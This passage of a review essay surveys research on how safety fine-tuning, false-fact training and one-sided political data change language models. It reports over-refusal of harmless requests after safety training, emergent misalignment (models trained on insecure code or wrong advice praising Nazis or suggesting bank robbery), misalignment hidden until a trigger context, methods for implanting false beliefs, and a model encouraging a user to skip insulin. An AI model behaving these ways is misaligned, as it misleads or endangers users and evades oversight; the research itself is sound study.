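To get such refusals, Lee and colleagues told the model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse. They discarded any answers that a separate safety program flagged, then trained the model on the rest with the instruction removed. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 10% of the harmful requests in one test, down from 38%, and its average reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on examples from a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. Those examples included ordinary answers to harmless prompts as well as refusals, which suggests that training on unfamiliar text can harm reasoning whether or not the text contains refusals.

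The length of the written thoughts matters too. A reasoning model does well partly because it works through many steps, and DirectRefusal gives it a thousand examples of stopping almost immediately. When Lee and colleagues removed the thoughts from their refusal examples but kept them in the harmless ones, the reasoning average of an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and the model also became less safe. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the model's learned behavior, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

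A model may need very little training to start refusing. Xie and colleagues found that training on ten examples raised the share of safe answers from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They infer that the model could already recognize harmful requests and that training activated the refusals. This would help explain why a developer can add refusals without changing much else. A related idea is that safety training changes a model's outputs more than its internal workings. However, in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat this idea as a hypothesis about particular models, not a settled explanation.

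### Methods that reduce the loss

Developers can limit the damage with low-rank training, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When Xie and colleagues combined this with reworded refusals, s1.1-7B gave safe answers to 99% of harmful requests and its reasoning average rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%. With the original wording, low-rank training did not harm reasoning either, but the model did not learn to refuse, so reasoning scores need to be judged alongside safety scores.

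In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) identify a second cause of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every word of a fixed refusal text, even when that text is in the model's own style. But the first few words of a response usually determine whether it is a refusal. Fu and colleagues compared a model with a copy given safety instructions and found that the two models' predictions differed most within the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words), especially at openings such as "Sure" and "Here".

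In this method, the model writes an answer. A frozen copy of the model, given safety instructions, then supplies probabilities for the next word at each point in that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities towards them. The parts where the two already agree, which include most of the later text, hardly change the weights. Across five models, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed examples.

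Sun and colleagues deal with the conflict more directly. At each training step, they calculate one change to the weights that would improve safety, *s*, and another that would improve reasoning, *r*. For a small step, *s* harms reasoning only if the inner product *s*·*r* is negative. In that case they replace *s* with

*s*′ = *s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*

which removes the part of *s* that opposes *r*. For example, in a model with only two weights, let *r* = (1, 0) and *s* = (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so *s*′ = (0, 2). The new step keeps the part of the safety change that does not affect reasoning.

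With this method, average accuracy in mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8% in a 7-billion-weight model and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% in one twice that size. The smaller model fell much further on one of the two coding tests, from 39.8% to 33.7%, while the larger model improved slightly on the same test. Sun and colleagues also trained on mathematics and coding problems alongside the safety examples, so the extra practice may have offset some of the damage. Removing the correction from the 7-billion-weight model lowered its score by another 2.5 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on that coding test. Their grader scored the written reasoning as well as the answers, which carries its own risks.

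A small conflict between refusing and reasoning may remain whatever the method. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared two directions in the internal activity of two models, with 3 and 7 billion weights. One direction separates refusals from other answers, and the other separates correct from incorrect reasoning. The cosine of the angle between them, which would be 0 if they were unrelated and −1 if they were exact opposites, averaged about −0.13 and was negative throughout the middle and later layers of both models. This is evidence that better reasoning slightly weakens safety. It also suggests that pushing a model towards refusal works slightly against correct reasoning, but an overlap this small could hardly explain a loss of 31 points.

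Most of these experiments used models with no more than 32 billion weights. Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

### Refusing harmless requests

Reasoning tests don't measure a more obvious problem, over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a process only wants to stop a program from running. A chatbot that refuses has failed at a technical task, even if it could have given the right answer.

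The lead researcher of the study on the first few words also measured over-refusal in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026). The team tested a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The model refused 1.6% of them before safety training, 41.2% after a method called SafePath and 36.4% after training on STAR-1. Other researchers got very different results using the same methods on the same model.

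| Training | Fu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Lee and colleagues, low-rank training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3% | 1.2% |
| STAR-1 | 36.4% | 30% | 2.4% |
| SafePath | 41.2% | not tested | 0.0% |

The low over-refusal figures in the last column can result from weak safety training. After Lee and colleagues' low-rank training on STAR-1, the model still answered 53% of the harmful requests in one test, down from 57%. It refused few harmless requests because it had barely learned to refuse harmful ones. But over-refusal doesn't depend only on how strict a model is. When Sun and colleagues rewarded their model for answering harmless prompts that sound dangerous, its over-refusal on XSTest fell from 42% to 10%, while its average safety score fell only from 99% to 96%.

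In the ten-example experiment, which had the same weakness, the model of Xie and colleagues refused none of the harmless prompts before training and between 48% and 70% afterward. With ten examples from one dataset, all of them harmful requests, it refused 56% of the harmless prompts. With the full dataset, which also contained harmless requests, it refused 19%. The model apparently needs more varied examples to learn when not to refuse.

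Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, found that a model's tendency to refuse can make its answers less helpful in ways that counting refusals would miss. They gave harmless prompts that sound sensitive to four large models and to versions altered to remove that tendency, then had another model judge which answer was more helpful. On two of the three sets of prompts, the original models refused hardly more often than the altered ones, but the judge still often preferred the altered models' answers, mainly because they contained more usable information. The loss of helpfulness was generally greater in other languages than in English.

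After a refusal, users at least know to look elsewhere, but they may not notice a missing step in an otherwise helpful answer, so incomplete answers are a dependability problem. Yoon and colleagues chose prompts close to forbidden subjects because ordinary harmless tasks rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. The degradation they measured therefore occurs mostly near contested topics, much as Loury's account of self-censorship would suggest for people.

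### Classifying hate speech

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) tested how well language models identify hate speech. More constrained models were right 69.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for models with minimal safety training. The less constrained models were also easier to sway when the researchers gave them political personas. Both results run against some people's expectation that less constrained models judge sensitive material more objectively. A 2025 version of the paper had put the constrained models' accuracy at 78.7%, which is 9.7 percentage points higher than the 2026 figure.

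The models compared are finished ones that may differ in many other ways, and Selvaganapathy and Nasim warn against attributing the gap to safety training alone. Classifying hate speech is also close to the contested topic. Safety training often includes examples of abusive language, which could teach a model to recognize it.

By contrast, the earlier *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) concluded that safety training had made models worse at detecting obvious racial slurs. Both findings could be true of different models, because a developer can train a model either to label a slur as hateful or to avoid dealing with it. Neither finding is much evidence of how safety training affects tasks unrelated to hate speech.

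### Changing the pretraining data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to see how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI by discarding about 9% of the documents, then repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total amount of text the same. For others, they added artificial documents about AI systems behaving well.

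The added documents greatly reduced harmful choices, as intended. In invented scenarios, the unmodified model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31% and a model with the added documents 9%. After all the models had the same further training, Tice and colleagues gave them seven tests of general ability, including school mathematics, factual recall and following instructions. The unmodified model averaged 0.49 out of 1, the filtered model 0.48, and the models with added documents between 0.45 and 0.47.

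Filtering out one subject therefore did almost no harm to general performance, and adding approved material lowered it slightly. Individual scores varied more. The model that received the extra documents throughout its training scored 0.74 on a set of easy science questions, compared with 0.85 for the unmodified model, but two models that received them only near the end scored 0.83. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even the unmodified model solved only 35% of the school mathematics problems, so these tests could not have detected a loss of ability at harder technical work.

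## Training a model to state what it represents as false

Political authorities often require people to state falsehoods, not just keep silent. Soviet biologists had to affirm Lysenko's doctrine, and Chinese officials had to report harvests that did not exist. A developer does something similar by fine-tuning a model on answers that contradict what it learned earlier. Researchers have tested the side effects, mostly using falsehoods with no political content, such as a wrong baking temperature.

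Researchers say that a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true in its answers and internal activity. This shorthand does not imply that a model has convictions as a person does.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every training answer contained code with an undisclosed security flaw that the user had not asked for. Afterwards the model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, false answers to factual questions and dangerous medical advice. The main test was eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell to 47.4%.

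Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned, so training on flawed code is not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that a helpful assistant might well write flawed code for a teacher, whereas hiding the flaws from a user implies bad intentions.

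Training a model on wrong advice has the same effect as training it on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. All of these copies became misaligned, but copies trained on correct answers did not. After training on wrong car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

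To find out why, Wang and colleagues split the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active. One, which they called the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed the bad behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found comparable features in four openly published models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

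According to this explanation, bad training data strengthens a character that the model already learned from similar text. This is closer to Alexander's claim about character than to the logical route in his parable, because wrong advice about brakes implies nothing about robbing banks.

However, the change is uneven. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which most resembled its training data. Some people doubt that "misaligned" is the right word. In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code proposed mandatory kindness and a global network of empathy centres when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. That answer is unlike GPT-4o but hardly malicious.

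None of the eight standard questions involves technical work, so they provide evidence about dependability but almost none about capability. A model that gives malicious advice about money may still write excellent code, but a careful user would have to check the code for sabotage.

Examples that teach a constraint would usually be a small part of a much larger training set. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data can hide the damage instead of removing it. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they told the model to format its answers as Python text, the figure was 22.3%. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes for other dishes. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but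 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A constraint could similarly make a model unreliable only in contexts that resemble the contested topic, and an ordinary test would miss this.

### Five degrees of wrongness

Insecure code and bad medical advice can hurt people, so a model trained on them might simply be learning to be harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) removed this explanation by training on false but harmless answers. They suspected that the misalignment depends on how strongly the model disbelieves the answers it learns to give.

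Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion weights, and questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They first instructed the model to answer each question wrongly, then had it rewrite every answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated how wrong the results were, and the researchers sorted them into five groups. They deleted the instructions, leaving only questions and confident wrong answers, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. They trained further copies on correct answers.

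In one of the mathematics problems, the maximum reward in a computer game is half of 240, and a program got 90% of the maximum. The right answer for the program's reward is 0.9 × 120 = 108. The table shows a smaller Qwen model's wrong answers to this problem and to a trivia question.

| Degree of wrongness | Working for the mathematics problem | Final answer | Where is the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|---|
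| 1 | Sets up 120 × 0.90 correctly, then miscalculates | 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | Uses a maximum of 360 instead of 120 | 324 | London |
| 5 | Uses a maximum of 480, changes 90% to 10%, then multiplies by 0.5 | 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief in two ways. First, they gave the model a multiple-choice question with the true answer and one wrong answer of each degree, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They rotated the options so that a preference for a particular letter would not affect the result.

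The other measure was a linear probe. When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe turns this list into a single score, *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is a list of fixed weights and *b* is a constant. Researchers choose *w* and *b* using statements they know to be true or false, so that true statements score higher. A high score on a new statement means the model's internal activity resembles the activity that true statements produce.

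In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In each of the four subjects, misalignment correlated with how strongly the original model represented the training answers as false. The correlation was above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute.

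The models lost little general capability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell slightly after some of the trivia training but did not fall further as the answers became more wrong. The loss may have been small partly because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only low-rank training, which also protected reasoning in Xie and colleagues' refusal experiments.

After training, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but it still assigned a higher probability to the truth in multiple-choice questions. However, the more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe could distinguish such answers from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

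Another possible cause is absurdity. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is harder to believe than one that puts it in Madrid, but it also sounds more like a prank. The model may be learning to play a character who enjoys misleading people. Wang and colleagues found that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But their measure of misalignment excluded absurd answers, which models trained on obvious errors gave more often. The experiment with five degrees of wrongness cannot separate the effects of disbelief and absurdity.

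### One false fact at a time

In their second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact for each model, as a developer might when updating a model's knowledge. They chose 12 facts that the original model clearly believed, including Britain's departure from the European Union and the passage of Germany's law legalizing cannabis, and wrote 120 questions for each. One was whether a phone plan with EU roaming would work on a trip from London to Paris.

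Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had the model write two sets of false answers to these questions. For the *instructed* set, they told it to answer incorrectly, based on the claim that Britain had voted to remain, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false. For the *immersive* set, they described a world in which Britain had remained, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They again deleted the instructions before training. Models trained on either set stated the false claim when they answered new questions.

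They then used the probe to measure how much of the original belief had survived:

surviving belief = (*T* − *F*) / *σ*

Here *T* is the average score of statements expressing the truth, *F* is the average score of statements expressing the falsehood, and *σ* is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. If *T* is 1.5, *F* is 0.5 and *σ* is 0.5, the surviving belief is 2. A negative value means the falsehood has displaced the truth.

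Among the instructed models, those with more surviving belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on the other set, so surviving belief accounts for about 92% and 59% of the variation between facts. These figures come from only a dozen facts, and the 0.96 excludes Pluto, whose model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict.

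The immersive version did less harm on both sets of questions for 11 of the 12 facts. For the other, about mitochondria, it did less harm on Betley's questions and about the same on the rest. This comparison is better evidence than the correlation because it holds the fact and the questions constant. If the framing made no difference, the immersive version would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing less harm on Betley's questions for all 12 facts. However, the gap was tiny for some facts.

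Belief does not explain the whole difference between the two versions, because immersive models tended to be less misaligned even at the same level of surviving belief. The instructions given for the instructed set may also have affected the tone of its answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked seven facts, and on all of them the instructed answers produced more of the internal activity associated with sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please).

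The relationship between the probe and misalignment also differed between the two experiments. In the most misaligned models, the probe distinguished truth from falsehood least well in the experiment with five degrees of wrongness, but best in the one with single facts. "Internal inconsistency" can describe both patterns, but a developer could not use the probe score alone as a warning sign. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also did not change a model's belief directly while keeping the training text the same, so their evidence that disbelief causes misalignment is weaker than Wang and colleagues' evidence about the toxic persona.

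The second experiment also produced a sign of damage to ordinary work. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report capability tests for two of the facts, Brexit and the cannabis law. MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the original, but the models trained on instructed falsehoods did 5 to 8 points worse at following precise instructions than models trained on the true version. These instructions have nothing to do with Brexit, and following them matters in almost any technical task. This is a small case of spillover with a good control, but it rests on two facts and one training run for each.

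A developer would find it hard to detect the risk by screening the training data. Llama Guard, a program that flags unsafe text, flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact set, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged more than 75% of the answers in sets of bad medical and risky financial advice. The filters screened for harmful content, and false factual claims, such as a wrong claim about Brexit, contain almost none.

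### Making a model believe the falsehood

If disbelief causes the damage, a developer might try to make the model believe the falsehood more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, mostly on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They gave the model a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation, directly edited the weights associated with the fact, or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treated the falsehood as true.

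One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how deeply training had implanted this claim, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks that depended on the baking temperature, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false and instructed it to reason from first principles. In another test, they had a second model argue against the falsehood for four turns.

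Direct editing mostly failed. The persuasive instruction affected the model's work, but the model often dropped the belief when challenged. The invented documents had the deepest effect, and the model's answers often defended the falsehood with details from them. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made little difference.

Even this method was less successful with falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text containing the law, it identified the law as false.

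Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a collection of over 10,000 false facts. One of them, that light travels more slowly than sound and so people hear thunder before they see lightning, is very close to the doctrine in Alexander's parable. They put it in the most implausible of their four categories, and most facts in that category were hard to implant.

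An implanted falsehood does affect technical work that depends on it. The oven code used the wrong temperature, and the false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. This is the logical route in Alexander's parable, and it can affect tasks several steps away from the original claim.

Implanted falsehoods show less sign of spreading to unconnected beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger translated a model's intermediate activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". After the model was trained on documents about one falsehood, these terms no longer appeared often for that claim, but they still did for other false claims. *what happens when you train models on false facts* likewise reports that a small Llama model's beliefs about unrelated control statements remained largely stable.

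Sutradhar and Roger did find one broader loss. Models trained on documents about a single falsehood scored as well as before on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, but became much worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts and an invented river called the Ondari. The score on the real-or-fictional test was the average probability the model gave to "real" for 24 real things minus its average for 24 fictional ones.

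The names on this list had no special connection with the implanted facts, so the loss looks like spillover. It might come from training on thousands of documents full of invented details rather than from contradicting a belief. Another of Sutradhar and Roger's models kept most of the ability. They trained it on documents about many false facts, each with a label stating the fact, so the model could learn to accept a claim only when the label was present. They also included true documents and ordinary conversations, which may have helped.

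A developer who wants a model to assert a falsehood may therefore have to choose between two kinds of damage. The model's related calculations will be wrong if it comes to represent the falsehood as true, and its behaviour may get worse on unrelated subjects if it doesn't. The second risk should be greatest for obvious falsehoods, because they are the hardest to make a model represent as true. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have not tested this with invented documents, and all their results come from Qwen and Gemma models.

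### People who affirm what they reject

Sergei Vavilov endorsed Lysenko in public but not in his diary. He resembles an instructed model, which states the falsehood while its internal activity still favours the truth. Kuran's term "preference falsification" describes a similar gap between what people say in public and what they privately prefer. A biologist who sincerely converted to Lysenko's theory would be more like an immersive model. If the comparison held, reluctant conformists would become less trustworthy in general than sincere converts.

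The Soviet cases give little support to this prediction. The wheat breeder Luk'ianenko lied about his methods in 1948 but still bred good wheat. Many scientists who had lived through the same years signed the 1955 letter against Lysenko. These are only a few cases, and no one measured how honest conformists and converts were about other matters.

People may be better at keeping one lie from leading to others because they know why they are telling it. Vavilov knew that he was protecting himself and his academy, so he had no reason to conclude that he was dishonest and should also falsify measurements. The instructed models learned from examples that gave no reason for the false answers, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had deleted the orders.

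Experiments that leave a reason in the training data support this explanation. Training on Betley's classroom examples, in which users asked for flawed code, did not cause broad misalignment on the standard questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues worded those questions like the classroom requests, 7.1% of answers from GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom examples were misaligned. They also trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers and kept the instruction to answer wrongly. The model later gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the same instruction was present, but none when the instruction asked for right answers. Keeping the reason in the training data largely confined the bad behaviour to situations where the reason applied.

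It is uncertain how far these results apply to political constraints. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say they have not tested censorship, in which a model learns to withhold or deflect information rather than contradict it. Their explanation also requires that the model already believe the truth. They rejected candidate facts about events after the model's training data ended, because the model had no belief to contradict. A developer who removed every accurate account of an event before the first stage of training might avoid this kind of conflict, but the model would then be ignorant of the event. Many political answers are also one-sided but defensible, and a model may have no firm belief that they are false.

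## Training a model on politically one-sided answers

A political answer can be one-sided without being false. One economist may stress that taxes on capital discourage investment and another that they reduce inequality, and both can cite real evidence. Training a model on either economist's answers would contradict little of what it has already learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute misalignment to a conflict between training and the model's beliefs, which should be weak or absent in this case. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested whether such training still changes a model's behaviour on other subjects.

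### From tax policy to criminal justice

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. For the main sets, they had a Claude model answer 200 technical economics questions from right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced standpoints. They told it to write dry academic prose and not to mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics. Other sets covered musical taste, workplace policy, business finance, food safety and the marketing of dietary supplements. All the sets passed OpenAI's moderation check for training data.

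To measure the effect, Graham and colleagues asked each model about many other topics before and after training. A judge, also GPT-4.1, rated the political lean of every answer from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing). The shift on a topic is

Δ = mean lean after training − mean lean before training

On criminal justice, for example, the mean was 0.65 before training and about 0.33 after training on right-leaning economics, a shift of −0.32.

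| Topic of the test questions | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| Hobbies, games and practical skills | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

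Graham and colleagues' training examples discussed only economics, but the models' answers also shifted on other subjects. Across ten political and cultural topics, the average shift was −0.20 for the right-leaning set and +0.20 for the left-leaning one. Graham and colleagues call this spread ideological generalisation. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) had already moved models to chosen parts of the political spectrum, but used openly political examples.

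The balanced set moved the model slightly to the right, by 0.05 on average. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so even a balanced account of economics can pull it rightward. Training for an apparently neutral goal can also move a model left. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score another model's answers, to prefer truthful statements, and found that they tended to acquire a left-leaning bias.

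Training on subjects other than economics also shifted the model's politics. Graham and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers that favoured country music over hip-hop, such as "Country every time". They then gave it the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government quiz that matches voters with parties. Its agreement with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, was 89%, compared with 24% for the unmodified model. Some of the answers also carried a moral message, such as one recommending songs without "filthy" lyrics, so the training set was not only about musical taste. Workplace advice that attributed problems to structural inequality moved the model left about 90% as far as left-leaning economics answers did.

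Training also changed the models' answers to questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose options such as right, clockwise and starboard about 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and about 41% for models trained on left-leaning economics. Graham and colleagues suspect a shallow association between words, because the models' choices between east and west did not change.

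### Mathematics, extremism and dangerous advice

Graham and colleagues also tested reliability. To measure extremism, they used 85 prompts that invited hard-right views, such as claims about race and intelligence, and 85 that invited hard-left views, such as support for political violence. Another 40 prompts came from imaginary users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and the judge scored how firmly the model pushed back. The extremism and pushback scores both run from 0 to 1. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

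| Training set | Hard-right extremity | Hard-left extremity | Pushback | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 94.6% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 94.1% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 94.8% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 94.5% |
| Right-leaning business finance | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 94.7% |
| Conservative musical taste | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 95.5% |
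| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 94.9% |
| Supplement marketing | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 95.5% |
| Accurate food advice, scientific tone | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 94.2% |
| Accurate food advice, wellness tone | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 94.5% |
| Pseudoscientific food advice | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 78.4% |

The extremity scores are hard to interpret. Balanced economics raised hard-right extremity as much as right-leaning economics did. When Graham and colleagues repeated this test with five answers per prompt instead of three, the scores were 0.40 for the right-leaning set, 0.29 for the balanced set and 0.14 for the original model. The balanced set therefore still produced more than half of the increase seen with the right-leaning set. The scoring may explain part of this increase, because the judge was instructed to give neutral answers a middling score. A model that explained a racist theory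 in a dry academic tone would therefore score as more extreme than one that condemned it. However, some answers were plainly extreme. For instance, the model trained on left-leaning economics defended violence as a means of redistributing power.

GSM8K accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original for every model except the one trained on pseudoscientific food advice. It fell slightly for ten of the others and rose slightly for nine, which looks like chance. But the test is too easy to reveal small losses in a model that already solves 94.6% of it, and is even less useful for the stronger models of 2026. A one-point fall from that score would mean nearly a fifth more errors. Harder tests can reveal more, as competition problems did in Huang and colleagues' refusal experiments. Graham and colleagues' result rules out a collapse in arithmetic, but not a loss of skill at difficult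 programming or long proofs.

The pseudoscience model lost 16 points on GSM8K and hardly ever corrected a delusion. When a user with diabetes blamed blocked chakras and described skipping insulin, the model encouraged the idea. Its training set was the only one with false answers, such as a claim that pasteurization destroys raw milk's natural defences. Those training answers also recommended trusting the senses over thermometers, which might have discouraged careful calculation, but nobody has tested that explanation.

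The supplement set contained no false claims. Each answer cited benefits with some research support, chose evidence selectively and ended by urging the customer to buy. Pushback still fell from 0.74 to 0.59. A sales assistant trained this way could be dangerous while scoring normally on mathematics. But stopping medication and selling supplements are both health matters, so this damage is fairly close to the training topic.

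The right-leaning business set, which covered topics such as pricing and portfolio allocation, is a stronger candidate for spillover. Pushback fell to 0.51 after training on it, compared with 0.73 for the left-leaning version and 0.67 for the balanced one. But training on academic right-leaning economics raised pushback to 0.82, so a right-wing slant alone does not explain the drop. The drop was seen in a single trained model, and Graham and colleagues do not specifically explain it. Most of the political sets left pushback about the same or raised it.

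### What kind of speaker gives such answers?

Graham and colleagues suggest that the training answers imply a particular kind of speaker, and that the model then answers other questions as that speaker would. In Loury's account of self-censorship, listeners make a similar inference when they ask what type of person would say such a thing.

Many mild answers can together be strong evidence of a speaker's politics. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be conservative or progressive, and a conservative is 1.1 times as likely as a progressive to give each answer. After five such answers, the odds that the speaker is conservative are 1.1⁵, or about 1.6 to 1. After 200, they are 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million to 1. This is only an illustration, since training does not literally perform this calculation and real answers are not independent.

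Graham and colleagues compared training with showing the original model five of the training examples and telling it to keep the same perspective on all topics. On new economics questions, this prompt produced most of the shift that training did. On the ten other topics, five left-leaning examples moved the model by about +0.15, compared with +0.20 for training, but five right-leaning examples hardly moved it (−0.01, compared with −0.20). A developer could therefore use a few examples to estimate the effect of training without training a model, but would have missed almost all of the right-leaning set's effect on the other topics. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, since the trained models had seen 200 examples four times each and the prompted model saw only five.

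The effect of tone is better evidence that the model learns about the speaker, because tone should make little difference if the model learns only facts and economic claims. Two of the food sets gave accurate answers to the same questions, one in the style of a scientist and the other in the style of a wellness magazine. Pushback was 0.82 after training on the scientist version and 0.58 after the wellness version, which also made the model more credulous about science, religion and architecture. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in a chatty tone but kept the arguments, the average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.13.

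Other experiments suggest that narrow examples can convey an identity to a model. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to behave in other ways as if it lived in that century. Graham and colleagues also cite a study of emergent misalignment by Soligo and colleagues, which found that a model learns a broad change of character more easily than a narrow one.

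Training on sports preferences gave a much less clear result. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. If the models had inferred a regional identity, the first should have become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both changed their political answers, but in similar ways and without a clear lean. They also became less coherent. The Southern model sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9 and then explained that marriage equality was a basic human right. Terry suggests that the models may have just learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do. A team name also gives much less information about a speaker than a paragraph on tax policy does.

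*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) located a partisan direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Pushing the activity along this direction reversed the model's stance on political prompts and sometimes made it invent politicians and organizations that suited the new stance. The inventions are a more serious reliability problem than the change of stance, because a reader could mistake them for facts. But fine-tuning does not push a model's activity directly, and Graham and colleagues have not yet tested whether a single internal political identity causes the shifts they found.

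Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, identified "general political neurons", parts of a model that affect its stance on many political topics. Freezing these neurons while training the model on one topic reduced the spread of the trained stance to other topics by 20% without making the model less useful. These neurons therefore account for only part of the spread.

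### Checks on the political shifts

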